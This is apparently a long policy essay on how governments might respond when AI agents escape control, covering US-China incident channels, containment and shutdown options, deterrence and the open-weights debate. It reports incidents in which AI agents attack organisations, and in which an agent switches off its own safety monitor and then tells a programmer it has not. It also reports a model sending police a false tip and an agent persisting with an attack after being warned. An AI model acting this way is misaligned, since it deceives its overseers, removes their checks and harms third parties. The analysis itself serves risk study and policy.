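The only government-to-government channel designed for AI incidents is between the United States and China, the two countries that build frontier models. On 20 September 2026, US Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent proposed an alert system to Chinese officials in New York, leaving out chip export controls (Stanciuc, *The US has proposed an AI incident alert system to China*, 2026). Five days later, after a summit between Presidents Trump and Xi, the White House announced a communication channel for incidents and a regular dialogue on AI's risks and benefits (Khaleej Times, *US, China to set up 'communication channel' for AI incidents*, 2026).

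*U.S. And China Vow Greater Cooperation On AI* (2026) quotes the two governments' announcements side by side. They are nearly identical, except that the American one says "SI", for super intelligence, where the Chinese one says "AI". The passages on the channel don't define an incident, set a deadline for reporting one, or mention third states. A week later, *U.S. to propose emergency AI notification system with China* (Brown, 2026) still presented the system as something the United States was going to propose, so the details were presumably unsettled. On 10 November, according to The Straits Times' *US and China should stay clear-eyed on AI cooperation and competition* (2026), Bessent said the two sides had agreed to establish a direct channel for serious incidents and that a meeting in Shenzhen later that month would take the dialogue further.

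Experts interviewed for VOA's *US, China plan AI incident channel* had different ideas about what should trigger a call. Paul Triolo, a consultant on Chinese technology policy, expected one trigger to be an autonomous agent accessing websites or other internet resources in either country without permission. Kyle Chan of the Brookings Institution thought the two sides would focus on serious physical or economic harm, such as an accidental AI attack that shuts down a hospital. His colleague Melanie Sisson wanted to include deliberate attacks as well as accidents, and wanted both leaders to be told quickly about incidents involving nuclear command systems.

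Triolo added that the United States and China would each first have to require their own major AI companies to report serious incidents, and would then have to agree on a threshold. This would do little about a cyber command in a third state, which reports to neither government. A threshold that counted only harm in the United States or China would also miss victims elsewhere. VOA mentions that an OpenAI agent breached an Australian government portal for health data, and such a breach matters even if it affects no American or Chinese system.

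Still, the channel could help with an agent from a third state. If unknown agents attacked American hospitals, China could say that they weren't Chinese and share what it had seen of them on its own networks. It could also pass a warning to North Korea, which might listen to China even if it would ignore the United States. A 1971 agreement offers a model for the missing clause. In it, the United States and the Soviet Union promised to notify each other of accidents with their own nuclear weapons and of unidentified objects detected by their missile warning systems, if these could create a risk of nuclear war between them. A similar promise on AI would cover agents that neither side recognised.

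China has some domestic emergency planning that such a line could connect to. According to *Emergency Response Measures for Catastrophic AI Risk* (2025), its national emergency plan of February 2025 lists AI security incidents alongside earthquakes and epidemics. But the usefulness of a line between two governments depends on the people using it. Kelly, Mishra and Murphy (2026) emphasize regular contact in *Before the first AI crisis, Washington and Beijing need a habit of talking*. This seems right, because an official is more likely to believe an embarrassing message from someone she already knows.

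For states without such a line, Chatham House proposes using international organisations, which can activate their own crisis procedures without waiting for governments to negotiate a treaty. The UN's office for digital technologies, for example, could write procedures for AI incidents that cross borders. A weak state might find it easier to report a failure to the UN than to the rival it was spying on. The UN office could pass on the warning, but it couldn't force a country's cyber command to switch anything off.

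### Helping a rival run its model safely

A government that believes a rival is running a dangerous model badly could offer to help. The United States has done this with nuclear weapons. In 1991, as the Soviet Union was breaking up, Senators Sam Nunn and Richard Lugar persuaded Congress to let the Pentagon spend $400 million to secure and dismantle Soviet weapons. Over the next two decades, their programme helped take more than 7,600 warheads out of service. It also paid for safer railway wagons and stronger containers for the warheads that remained. Critics objected that the aid freed Russia to spend more of its own money on new weapons. Russia kept American inspectors away from its most sensitive sites and let the main agreement lapse in 2013.

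The Nunn-Lugar programme operated under unusually favourable conditions, because Russia was short of money and both governments wanted fewer old warheads. But a cyber command that values its AI agents will want more of them.

The debate about weapon locks is closer to the AI case, because a lock makes a weapon safer to keep. Permissive action links are locks that stop anyone without the code from arming a warhead. In 1962 a Pentagon official described them in a public speech, partly hoping that the Soviet Union would adopt something similar. The *New York Times* reported in 2007 that the United States had spent about $100 million after the September 2001 attacks helping Pakistan guard its arsenal, but had not handed over the locks. American officials worried that sharing them might be illegal or give away design secrets, while Pakistani officials suspected that an American lock might contain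 a hidden switch for disabling their weapons.

A cyber command would be just as suspicious of monitoring software from a rival, with good reason, because a monitor reads everything the agents do. But software is easier to share than a lock, because a government can publish the code, and the command can inspect it and run it on a closed network without telling anybody. Britain's AI Security Institute already publishes the code for Inspect, its software for testing models.

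#### Whether help makes the danger worse

Assistance meant to make the programme safer could also make it more effective. A test that shows where an agent fails also shows the command how to make it a better hacker, and a monitor that catches careless actions will help the agents avoid detection. It makes sense to first offer help that has much less offensive value, such as a procedure for halting every agent quickly or a warning that a particular open-weight model hides its mistakes.

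Even purely protective help may encourage wider use. A government with good locks might store its warheads assembled rather than in pieces, and a general who trusts the system monitoring his AI agents might give them permissions he would otherwise have withheld. The government providing the help can't do much about this except make the limits of its tools clear.

Helping a state can also look like approval. The political scientists Peter Feaver and Emerson Niou wrote in 1996 about whether to condemn, strike or assist a new nuclear state. Assisting such a state may lead others to expect the same help if they build a bomb. This objection is weaker for AI. Most countries have signed a treaty against acquiring nuclear weapons, but no comparable rule forbids governments from running open-weight models, so helping them is less likely to look like approval of a violation.

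Emergency staff would be the hardest help for a government to accept, because they would see the list of targets. After Chernobyl, Moscow turned down official American assistance but admitted Robert Gale, an American bone marrow specialist, through a businessman with Soviet connections. If North Korea lost control of a Chinese open-weight model, engineers from the Chinese company that trained it might be welcome where American officials were not, and they would also know the model better.

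Bessent said in November that the United States and China plan to exchange best practices for testing advanced models before release and keeping them under human control. Both countries have frontier developers, but they could also share much of this material with states that have less expertise.

### Preparing at home

A government doesn't need a rival's consent to prepare for the rival losing control of an AI model. RAND's *Strengthening Emergency Preparedness and Response for AI Loss of Control Incidents* (Somani, Friedman and colleagues, 2025) offers the most systematic published advice. It found that governments had no common framework for analysing such incidents and no clear threshold for triggering an emergency response. Detection relied mostly on developers testing and monitoring their own models, which doesn't work for open models that people run and modify where the developer can't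 see.

Their recommendations fall under three headings:

- Detection. Governments and developers should agree on a definition of loss of control and on criteria for recognising it, improve their tests, and share information, including about who has large amounts of computing power.
- Escalation. Developers should decide in advance who must be told what, and rehearse it. Governments should consider compulsory incident reports, protect employees who disclose problems, and improve coordination with other countries.
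- Containment. Developers should prepare measures they can use quickly and adapt, and support research on better ones. Governments should help protect model weights from theft.

Much of this advice assumes a developer that the government can regulate. An agreed definition and threshold for loss of control would help most with a foreign copy, because officials in several countries could act on the same evidence without arguing about what to call it. Tracking computing power would probably miss an operation as small as six servers. Somani and colleagues warn that containment may fail if a system gains control of substantial resources before anyone detects it, and detection is likely to be late when the operator is hiding the problem. Whistleblower protection could be more useful than it looks if governments extended it to foreigners, because the officer who noticed the strange company name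 might then have told somebody other than his colonel.

#### Attribution in the "Robot Insurgency" exercise

RAND also tested how American officials might respond to a runaway AI. *Infinite Potential* (Smith, Boudreaux and colleagues, 2025) describes four runs, starting in spring 2025, of a two-hour exercise called "Robot Insurgency". Participants played the president's senior security advisers. They learned that a cyberattack on vehicles, drones, robots, and water and power systems had killed 26 people in Los Angeles, that similar attacks were happening worldwide, and that nobody knew who was responsible. In the second half, set a week later, they learned that uncontrolled AI agents were behind the attacks and were spreading around the world and taking over factories.

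The participants had great difficulty with the first half, because what they wanted to do depended on whom they blamed:

| Suspected attacker | Preferred response | Position of China |
|---|---|---|
| China | Treat the attack as an act of war and pre-empt Chinese moves elsewhere, such as in the Taiwan Strait | Enemy |
| Terrorists | Assemble a broad international coalition | Desirable member |
| A rogue AI agent | Lock down networks quickly to stop it spreading | Necessary partner |

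The United States could hardly mobilise against China and ask for its close cooperation at the same time, so participants looked for steps that would make sense whoever was responsible. They settled on strengthening defences for critical infrastructure and military communications, isolating data centres that might be compromised, and planning how to disable dangerous robots and vehicles. They also wanted a back channel to China, set up before any crisis, and a way to communicate if an AI agent had compromised the telephone network.

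When participants learned the truth in the second half, many thought an effective response might be nearly impossible because the agents had already spread so far. They asked for ways to counterattack, from cutting off one infected data centre to using electromagnetic weapons. Two of the groups discussed what to tell the public and could not agree whether to encourage people to smash suspicious machines, which might include equipment the authorities needed.

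Only about 17 of the roughly 50 participants were current or former officials, and the rest were mostly analysts, so the exercise is limited evidence of what a real government would do. It also made attribution easier than it might be in reality by giving participants the correct answer after a week. The attack on Hugging Face was attributed quickly because OpenAI recognised its own agents and admitted it.

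An agent that escaped from a less capable state's cyber command would fit none of the rows in the table. Investigators who traced it correctly would find the state's servers, targets and fine-tuned model, and would reasonably conclude that the state had attacked. Evidence of an accident, such as the stop order that the two copies ignored, would look like a cover story. Early contact is therefore more valuable, because a warning from the operator before serious damage occurs is much more believable than a denial afterwards.

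#### Planning shutdowns and limiting the damage

Gruetzemacher sorts containment measures into three classes by how much infrastructure they affect. Class 0 measures stay within a single facility. Class 1 measures shut down cloud regions or parts of the network, and Class 2 measures shut down critical infrastructure, such as power, on a large scale. A Class 2 shutdown would probably harm billions of people by interrupting food, water and medical care. For accidents that don't involve a hostile system, he recommends automatic circuit breakers like those that halt trading when share prices crash. If a system actively resists, he wants officials to escalate step by step and keep each measure in place until they have checked that the threat is gone, because they may have to start containment again if they restore the network while a dormant copy survives.

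His classes assume that the authorities can reach the infrastructure the system depends on. A government can shut down a cloud region at home but not a foreign cyber command's servers. It can still make its own hospitals and power grid harder to attack and quicker to repair, which helps regardless of who runs the agent. *The AGI Rideout Strategy for Reducing Strategic Risk and Promoting Stability* (Frelinger and Mueller, RAND, 2026) recommends that the United States put avoiding disaster and strengthening resilience ahead of either winning the AI race or slowing it. Gruetzemacher adds that leaders will be more willing to order a shutdown if they know the country can cope with one.

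### Sanctions, sabotage and strikes

Sanctions work slowly, and the United States already applies most of the available ones to North Korea and Iran. They could have more effect on a rich state that depends on foreign chips and cloud services, but even there they are better suited to changing how a state runs its models than to stopping a copy that has escaped. The invented cyber command lost control in about five weeks, which is less time than governments often need to agree on sanctions. Punishing a state that reports a loss of control would also discourage others from reporting one. American aviation partly addresses this problem by usually waiving the penalty for pilots who promptly report an unintentional breach of the rules. Governments could promise similar leniency to a state that gives early warning and helps with the clean-up.

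Cutting the operator's country off from the internet is faster. North Korea has very few internet links to the outside world, mainly through China and Russia, and in January 2022 a single American hacker repeatedly knocked its public network offline. A cutoff would interrupt agents working from Pyongyang, but some North Korean hackers work from abroad, and copies of the model on foreign servers would keep running.

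Sabotage can reach machines that have no internet connection. Stuxnet, a program discovered in 2010, destroyed about a thousand centrifuges at an Iranian uranium plant and probably got there on a memory stick. It also spread to tens of thousands of other computers, but did little harm there because its makers designed it to attack only one kind of installation. The operation took years to prepare, so it is a poor model for responding to an emergency.

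#### The deterrence argument

Hendrycks and colleagues propose using the threat of such attacks to prevent the danger from arising. They call this Mutual Assured AI Malfunction, by analogy with the nuclear doctrine of mutual assured destruction. A state that rushes to dominate AI may lose control of its system, which endangers everyone, or keep control and threaten its rivals' survival. Either way, its rivals have reason to stop it, by secretly sabotaging its training runs or, at the extreme, bombing its data centres. If every state expects this, none should try to dominate. Hendrycks and colleagues think the AI superpowers are already in this position. To keep it stable, they recommend that states communicate clearly how they would escalate, be open about what happens in their data centres, and build the centres away from cities.

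They aim this threat at superpowers, and there are good reasons not to extend it to a weak state that only runs a model. The threat depends on a target that others can see and damage. A frontier training project occupies a huge data centre for months, and a saboteur who corrupts the run can set it back a long way. The cyber command has six servers and no training run to sabotage. If a missile destroyed the servers, the command could load the same weights onto other machines. If copies of the model had already escaped, the strike would leave them running and destroy the logs that showed where they might have gone.

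The threat of a raid may also provoke hastier deployment. Israel's 1981 bombing of Iraq's Osirak reactor delayed one project, but the political scientist Målfrid Braut-Hegghammer concluded thirty years later that it had pushed Iraq into a secret and more determined effort to build a bomb. A state that expected raids on its AI unit might make its agents harder to supervise by scattering its servers, telling fewer people about them, and giving the agents standing orders in case officers could no longer reach them.

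A narrower threat might avoid some of these problems. A government could threaten to disable the servers if attacks on its hospitals continue for another two days, which would give the operator a reason to find and halt its agents. But the operator can comply only while it still has control, and the cyber command's general gave his order too late. Hendrycks and colleagues themselves say that defining such thresholds and watching rivals' projects are open-ended problems that no technical fix will settle.

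A strike could also start a war, and North Korea has nuclear weapons. The damage from its AI agents would have to be extraordinary to justify that risk, and the attacker would have to be very sure it had found the right building.

### Last resorts against a system that has spread worldwide

*Evaluating Select Global Technical Options for Countering a Rogue AI* (Vermeer, RAND, 2025) examines three options the United States could use by itself, at short notice, against a rogue AI anywhere in the world, and finds none likely to be reliable. It assumes a system that has spread or will soon spread globally and is about to cause a catastrophe. The cyber command's two copies are far from that point, and a moderately capable open-weight model might never reach it.

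#### Electromagnetic pulse

A nuclear warhead detonated high above the ground produces an electromagnetic pulse that can damage electronics over a wide area. The pulse peaks at about 50,000 volts per metre, enough to induce 500 volts in a conductor one centimetre long. A windowless, metal-clad building would reduce this about tenfold. Modern devices also have some protection against static electricity, so nobody can know how many would fail unless it is tried.

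One explosion could have some effect across more than a million square kilometres, but only about 100,000 square kilometres would receive over three quarters of the maximum strength. Vermeer estimates that covering the mainland United States at that strength would take 50 to 100 explosions, and covering a tenth of the world's land would take about 150, with pauses between them for the atmosphere to recover.

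The pulse from one explosion could cover most of North Korea, which has an area of about 120,000 square kilometres, and would reach South Korea and north-eastern China in weaker form. Servers in a concrete basement might survive, and copies of the AI in more distant countries would be unaffected. The pulse would also wreck power grids and communications that people would need to fight the AI. The main reason to doubt this option is that other nuclear powers could not distinguish it from the start of a nuclear attack and might respond with nuclear weapons. Vermeer adds that if the authorities know where the AI is running, they would do better to cut the power there.

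#### Shutting down the internet

A global shutdown would aim to stop copies from spreading and coordinating. Vermeer considers three ways to do it:

- Withdrawing routes. Networks tell one another which addresses they can reach. If all the largest network companies withdrew this information at once, most of the internet would become unreachable. But many of those companies are outside the United States, and a capable AI might set up routes through smaller networks.
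- Disabling the address book. The domain name system translates names into numerical addresses, and 12 organisations run its 13 root servers. Nine are based in the United States, and the others are in Sweden, the Netherlands and Japan. Stored copies of the records would keep most lookups working for about a day, and an AI could use the numerical addresses directly.
- Breaking physical links. More than 1,000 exchange points and some 600 active or planned undersea cables carry the traffic. Disabling the 10 to 20 largest exchanges and some groups of cables would disrupt most of it, but private links and satellites would remain.

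The second method is the most practical for the United States, because it would require control of only a few organisations. All three would interrupt banking, emergency services, industrial control systems and some military functions. The main reason to doubt that they would work is that the internet's designers built it to keep working when parts of it fail. An AI would probably cope with the loss of domain names better than people would. Even a successful shutdown would leave every existing copy of the AI running where it was, and officials would have to organise the clean-up without the internet.

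#### AI sent against the rogue system

Vermeer's third option is to use one of two kinds of specialised AI tool. "Digital vermin" would copy themselves onto as many machines as possible and use up the computing power that the rogue system needs. A hunter/killer AI would find and delete the rogue system's copies. Either could in principle reach any connected machine, including those hijacked without their owners' knowledge, but not a closed network.

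An AI tool that entered computers all over the world could have harmful side effects, as a simpler program did in August 2003. Somebody released Welchia, a worm that removed another worm called Blaster and installed Microsoft's patch for the flaw that both exploited. While searching for machines, it generated so much traffic that it disrupted networks, including the US Navy's. The AI tool would also violate the sovereignty of almost every country, and some might treat it as an attack.

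The main doubt about such a tool is whether its makers could control it. It has to be good at breaking into systems and adapting to an opponent, and Vermeer suspects that restrictions strong enough to keep it under control might also make it lose to the rogue system. It would have one large advantage, because its makers could give it whole data centres while the rogue system had to find machines wherever it could. Vermeer considers such tools more likely to work than the other two options, though still highly speculative. Gruetzemacher would use them only to hunt down the remaining copies after other measures had contained the system, because they can't cut off its power or network access quickly enough to stop it spreading.

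## Whether the leading developers' advantage makes the danger small

Many researchers expect the worst failure to happen at a leading American or Chinese developer. If such a developer lost control of a model, governments would need most of the same responses as if a weaker state had. The sixth premise is that weaker states add substantially to the danger of losing control.

### The case against the sixth premise

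In AI safety debates in early 2025, a common view was that loss of control is mainly a problem for the leading developers. If models of a certain strength tend to escape, this should become obvious at those companies, where skilled people are watching, months before anybody can download a comparable model. The developers would then warn everyone, and other companies and governments would keep similar models from spreading.

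Some rogue copies might run anyway, but the leading developers would have stronger models to use against them. One researcher who designs safeguards for developers argued that the world is better off if the most powerful developers control their models, even if other people are careless. The controlled models could block attacks by rogue ones and compete with them for resources. For example, an escaped agent that tried to pay for its servers by doing programming work would have to compete with better and cheaper models from the leading companies.

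Pilz and colleagues add that even if models stop improving much and others catch up, the leading developers can run far more copies, and run them faster. The invented cyber command has 300 agents, while OpenAI ran tens of thousands in a single test.

The programmer Salvatore Sanfilippo, who writes as antirez, made a related argument in July 2026. He expects the first serious accident to happen inside a leading company while it is testing a new model, as in the attack on Hugging Face. Open models worry him less because developers publish them after testing, and after similar closed models have been on sale for a while. He thinks leaks are the real risk, since one employee with access and bad intentions could copy a model that the company never meant to publish. A leaked model could easily end up with a careless state, without the delay that precedes an open release.

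The leading developers run far more agents, which is a good reason to expect more failures there, but the cyber commands' agents may fail often enough to make up for it. Suppose thirty cyber commands run 300 agents each, or 9,000 in total, and the leading developers run a million. The commands' agents would have to fail about 110 times as often to cause the same number of failures. That is a large difference, but OpenAI's models became more than 100 times less prone to break into infrastructure when they ran with the set-up of its public products, which a cyber command wouldn't use. The million is a guess, and a failure at a leading developer could do more damage because its models are more capable.

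### Four replies, and how they fared in 2026

A critic of the view that this is mainly the leading developers' problem gave four replies in early 2025, when there were few real incidents to test them against:

1. Developers might not warn anyone. They had become more secretive and more commercial, and even the strongest promise of disclosure covered only models that the company had already deployed.
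2. Nobody had agreed on what evidence would count as a serious warning.
3. A warning from one developer wouldn't stop others from publishing their models, and one capable open model is enough to create the danger.
4. Governments had not committed themselves to restricting open models that turned out to be dangerous.

#### Whether developers gave warning

The leading American developers disclosed a good deal in 2026, though often slowly. The dates below come mostly from Associated Press' *A Timeline of Developments in AI Safety* (2026) and The Korea Times' *OpenAI says its AI agents disabled their own safety monitors* (2026):

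| Incident | When it happened | When the developer's role became public | Delay | How it came out |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI's agents attacked Hugging Face | From 11 July | 21 July | 10 days | OpenAI announced it after Hugging Face had reported an attack |
| OpenAI's agents disabled safety monitors | 3 and 6 October | 20 October | 17 and 14 days | OpenAI reported it |
| An Anthropic model sent police a false tip about a murder | 18 July | 9 October | 83 days | Anthropic reported it |
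| Anthropic's models broke into three organisations | From April | 30 July | At least 3 months | Anthropic searched its old test records |
| An OpenAI agent entered an Australian health data portal | 18 June | 24 September | 98 days | Australia's prime minister announced it |
| Google's Gemini hacked three companies | May | 18 September | About 4 months | Google confirmed it after a newspaper asked |

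The October incidents are the best evidence that developers will give warning. They happened during internal coding jobs, so OpenAI could probably have kept them secret. In the first, an agent that had been told not to send messages on the workplace chat app switched off alerts meant for the security team. In the second, an agent removed its own monitor while copying code, then told the programmer it hadn't.

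The Google and Australian cases support the critic. Google spoke about its case only when the *Wall Street Journal* asked, and the Australian prime minister complained that OpenAI had taken too long. Some of the delays have a more innocent explanation. Anthropic, for example, didn't know about its earliest break-in for about three months. A list of disclosed incidents also can't show how many stayed secret. Every developer in the table is American, yet many of the strongest open models come from Chinese companies, whose warnings would matter more to a state that downloads its model.

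#### Whether anybody could act on the warnings

The lack of an agreed standard is still a problem. Stuart Russell, a computer scientist at Berkeley, said in November that "significant loss of control events" were already happening at OpenAI, according to Hindustan Times' *‘Significant loss of control’*. Other critics blame poor security at the companies, and none of the incidents meets the definition Bengio and colleagues use. OpenAI said it had no satisfying explanation for why its agents had disabled the monitors. A developer can act without a standard, as OpenAI did in September when it held back GPT-6.1 Astra over its researchers' safety concerns. But other companies and governments will find it much harder to act on a warning when nobody agrees what it means.

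Events in July strongly supported the reply that one developer's warning won't stop the others. Six days after OpenAI announced that its agents had attacked Hugging Face, Moonshot AI published the weights of Kimi K3. Nothing connected Kimi K3 to the attack, so Moonshot wasn't ignoring a warning about its own model. But if each company can reasonably say that another company's accident doesn't apply to it, a warning from the leading developers will do little to slow the spread of models.

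Governments have done little to restrict dangerous open models. The Korea Times reports that President Trump has urged the industry to police itself. Axios' *Anthropic CEO Dario Amodei says he does not support open-weight AI ban* (2026) reports that his administration had considered measures against open models, including sanctions on Chinese developers accused of distilling American ones. These measures would mainly have addressed copying, not the risk of a model escaping. China's draft export controls are the best evidence against the critic, although the reported thresholds measure a model's size and ranking, not its behavior.

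### Whether defences can be ready in time

A warning helps only if people can put protective measures in place before weaker actors get the same capability. While the leaders are still ahead, somebody has to recognise the capability, develop a defence and persuade the people at risk to install it.

Helen Toner, a former member of OpenAI's board, calls this period an "adaptation buffer" in *Nonproliferation is the wrong approach to AI misuse* (2025). She thinks governments can't keep a fixed level of capability from spreading for long, because the cost of reproducing it keeps falling. She compares the problem to an imaginary world in which building a nuclear weapon takes less and less uranium. Inspectors could watch the big enrichment plants at first, but would eventually have to watch anyone with a large plot of land, because ordinary soil contains a little uranium.

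She sees two ways to lengthen the buffer. Developers can delay the spread of a capability for a limited time, for instance by keeping new models private, and researchers can get better at predicting which capabilities are coming. The time could be used to train the companies that run power and water systems, build better security tools with the newest models, and plan how to recover from a large attack. *Societal Adaptation to Advanced AI* (Bernardi, Mukobi and colleagues, 2024) also argues for adaptation, because restricting the spread of AI becomes less feasible as more developers appear.

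Toner says her argument covers misuse, not loss of control, and she is less hopeful about adapting to machines more capable than people. That caution makes sense for a model that can outwit its defenders. But an agent that escapes from a weaker state will probably be somewhat behind the best models, and it would need the same unpatched software and stolen passwords as a human hacker, so ordinary security work should help a great deal against it.

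#### How long defenders take

Open models were about three months behind closed ones in late 2025. Verizon's 2026 data breach report, summarised in Help Net Security's *Verizon DBIR* (2026), gives some indication of what defenders can do in that time. The median time to patch a software flaw fully was 43 days, up from 32 a year earlier, though this presumably excludes flaws that nobody finished fixing. Organisations had fully fixed only 26 per cent of the flaws that attackers were already known to be using, down from 38 per cent. These figures predate the recent surge in flaws found with AI, so patching was already slowing before it.

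Suppose a developer needs two weeks to recognise that its new model can find a certain kind of flaw, software makers need four weeks to find and fix such flaws in their own products, and organisations take 43 days to install the fixes. The total is 85 days, just within a three-month lag of about 91 days. Even on these optimistic guesses, about half the fixes would take longer than 85 days, because 43 days is a median. With a lag of 22 months, at the upper end of Epoch AI's earlier range, defenders would have time for much more than patching.

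The one large attempt to use a head start in this way began in April 2026, when Anthropic gave about 50 partners early access to its Claude Mythos Preview model so they could look for flaws in important software. Anthropic's *Project Glasswing* (2026) reports that by 22 May they had found more than ten thousand serious flaws, and that the limit was now how fast people could check, report and fix them. Anthropic's public count, quoted by Openwall (2026), showed that 1,596 flaws had been reported to 281 open-source projects and that 97 of those flaws, about 6 per cent, had been patched.

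That percentage should have risen since, because some of the reports must have been only days old. In *Anthropic's Project Glasswing Update*, Schneier (2026) also finds something odd about the data and criticises Anthropic for not releasing details. Companies that control their own code can fix flaws much faster. According to Resilient Cyber's *The Receipts Are In*, business users of an Anthropic security tool fixed 2,100 flaws in three weeks, or about 100 a day. Volunteers who maintain open-source software must handle reports from outsiders and can't make anyone install their fixes.

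The leading developers' models seem very good at finding weaknesses, but people may not fix those weaknesses before a less capable state has a similar model. A head start helps a large bank more than it helps a hospital with old equipment and one administrator.

#### When a stronger model is a poor defender

Pilz and colleagues point out that some technologies favour the attacker so heavily that even a stronger model can't provide a good defence. Biotechnology may be one of them, since a model might help someone design a toxic agent faster than a better model could find a cure. The leaders' advantage is also smaller against a well-funded authoritarian state than against an individual. A defensive model may need access to sensitive networks and permission to act there without human approval, which is itself risky.

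A model used for defence also has to be under control itself. Anthropic's review of the incident at Britain's AI Security Institute found it "very difficult" to turn its Mythos 5 model away from the attack once it had begun, even after the company had told the model that it was on the wrong path and dealing with real people. Anthropic says its newer models are less likely to do this, but a hospital would want good evidence of that before giving one access to its network.

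Being careful also conflicts with staying ahead. If a leading developer delays a model to make it safer, as OpenAI did with GPT-6.1 Astra, others have more time to catch up. The delay may well be worth it, but it shortens the lead that defenders rely on. A developer could reduce this problem by letting defenders use the delayed model under supervision before its general release.

### Models that improve after publication

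People can keep improving a published model after its release, but measuring a lag assumes that its capability stays fixed. In early 2025, Muennighoff, Yang and colleagues improved an open model from Alibaba's Qwen family that was a few months old. They fine-tuned it on 1,000 problems with worked reasoning, which took 26 minutes on 16 chips. Its score on a hard mathematics competition for American school students rose from about 27 to 57 per cent, helped by a method that makes the model reason for longer.

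In early 2025, one commenter concluded that governments shouldn't judge an open release only by what the model can do at the time. Meta released its largest Llama 3 model in July 2024, before developers had published a good way to train models to reason at length. By the following February, someone could probably have added much of this ability cheaply. Similarly, a model that can't copy itself across the internet when its developer tests it might be trained to do so two years later, when a better method appears.

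In that case, there may be almost no lead time. The weights would already be on thousands of computers when somebody discovered the method, so a weaker state would need only the method or an improved copy of the model that someone else had published. Toner lists several things that could defeat her own strategy, including a sudden improvement in the hacking ability of models that have already spread.

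Better training can't turn every old model into a frontier one, and the leaders can apply the same method to stronger models. But defences against old models still have to allow for later improvements to those models. Developers could help by testing, before they publish a model, how much the best available fine-tuning improves it, though they can't test methods that nobody has invented.

### Many operators running the same weights

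Part of the case for the sixth premise is that many small risks add up. If each operator independently had a 1 per cent chance of serious failure per year (a made-up figure), the chance of at least one failure in a year would be 9.6 per cent with ten operators and 26 per cent with thirty. Over ten years, the chance with thirty operators would rise to 95 per cent.

Operators that run the same weights are not independent, and this can change the odds a great deal. In the extreme case, there is a 1 per cent chance each year that something triggers a shared fault in all thirty operators' models, and otherwise none of them fails. In a middle case, each operator gets half its risk from the shared fault and half from its own mistakes:

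| Source of the risk | Chance of any failure among ten operators | Chance of any failure among thirty operators | Average failures a year among thirty |
|---|---|---|---|
| Each operator's own mistakes | 9.6% | 26% | 0.3 |
| Half own mistakes, half a shared fault | 5.4% | 14% | 0.3 |
| A shared fault only | 1% | 1% | 0.3 |

The average number of failures is the same in every row. When all the risk comes from a shared fault, most years have no failures, but a bad year has thirty at once. That could be much worse than thirty failures spread over a century, because the same small group of cloud companies and security teams would have to respond to all thirty together and might remove copies too slowly to stop them multiplying.

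Shared weights also have an advantage. The fault might appear in one country weeks before it appears in the others, because operators give their agents different tasks and permissions. If the first operator reported it, the other 29 could switch off their agents or install the same correction. The secrecy of intelligence services makes such a report less likely, so a reporting channel that protects them from embarrassment would be valuable.

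A fault that comes from the developer's training may appear at the developer first. If a state steals a model from OpenAI, OpenAI runs many more copies of it and will probably see the fault sooner. The theft then adds less to the total danger than one would expect from the number of operators. Weaker states add more danger when they cause a failure by doing something the developer doesn't do, such as fine-tuning the model on deception, removing its monitors or leaving it unsupervised for weeks. They also add more when they miss a fault that the developer would catch in an hour.

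### The case for wide access

Publishing fewer models is the most direct way to reduce the number of careless operators, but it would also take capable models away from defenders. On 24 July 2026 Microsoft released a letter, *Open Weights and American AI Leadership*, asking the US government to avoid premature restrictions on open models. By 3 August more than 270 companies and organisations had signed it, including Google, OpenAI, Meta and Nvidia. The signatories accept that open weights carry risks but argue that banning them is the wrong response.

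#### Defenders need capable models

The signatories say that if attackers have advanced AI, defenders need comparable models to detect attacks and practise against them. The attack on Hugging Face supports this. CBS News' *Open-weight AI models are more vulnerable to manipulation and can lack oversight* reports that the company wanted to investigate with closed models, but their guardrails misclassified the work as an attempted attack and blocked it, so the company used open-weight models.

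Governments can also cut defenders off from closed models. The Commerce Department's order to Anthropic in June cut off customers worldwide. A hospital in Kenya, for example, has good reason to want a model that no foreign official can switch off. Sanfilippo adds that open-source maintainers without access to special security programmes miss flaws they could otherwise find, while attackers can train open models further to find them.

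#### Outsiders can find faults

Outsiders who have a model's weights can examine it more thoroughly than a company's customers can. Much of the research on emergent misalignment depends on this access. The signatories also note that closed models can fail in ways nobody outside the company detects.

But finding a fault in an open model doesn't repair the copies already in use. The security company Mindgard took about a week to remove the restrictions on Moonshot's Kimi 2.6 by tampering with its instructions. Without further prompting, the model then wrote instructions for an assistant with even fewer restrictions. Mindgard told Moonshot about the problem but had received no reply, according to CBS News.

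#### Restriction concentrates power

The signatories warn that keeping advanced AI behind a few closed models gives a handful of companies too much control and creates "single points of failure". This concern also applies to loss of control, because if most of the world's governments used one company's model, a fault in it could affect them all at once, as in the calculation above. Having several good models would reduce that risk if their faults differed, though models trained on similar data may share some faults.

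Enforcing a lasting restriction would require a lot of power too. The Knight First Amendment Institute's *Do AI Risks Require Extraordinary Government Intervention?* points out that limiting nuclear weapons has taken a treaty, an international agency, decades of diplomacy and military action. That effort could focus on enriched uranium, but AI has no equally good bottleneck. Toner fears that a serious attempt to indefinitely keep capable models from spreading would become more invasive and less effective every year.

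#### What the critics accept

Some of the signatories have a commercial interest in open models, which help sell chips and cloud services. Tom's Hardware's *Nvidia and 24 other companies sign open-weights letter* noted on the day of publication that none of the first signatories sold access to a closed frontier model. That criticism became weaker when OpenAI and Google signed, since both sell such access.

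Anthropic did not sign the letter, and three days after it appeared the company's chief executive, Dario Amodei, replied in a post that Anthropic had never called for a ban and that open models without dangerous capabilities are a public good. But he doubts that wide access necessarily helps defenders more than attackers. His main example is biology, where a capable model might help someone make a pandemic virus quickly while a defence would take years. Anthropic sells closed models, so it has a commercial interest as well.

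Amodei wants mandatory tests for cyber, biological and alignment risks before the release of any sufficiently capable model, open or closed. The signatories also favour rigorous evaluation but don't call for making it compulsory. To address the danger from weaker states, such tests would have to cover the model as a careless operator might run it, with its refusals removed, fine-tuned on intrusions, given broad permissions and left unmonitored. Otherwise, a model that behaves well only on its developer's servers would pass.
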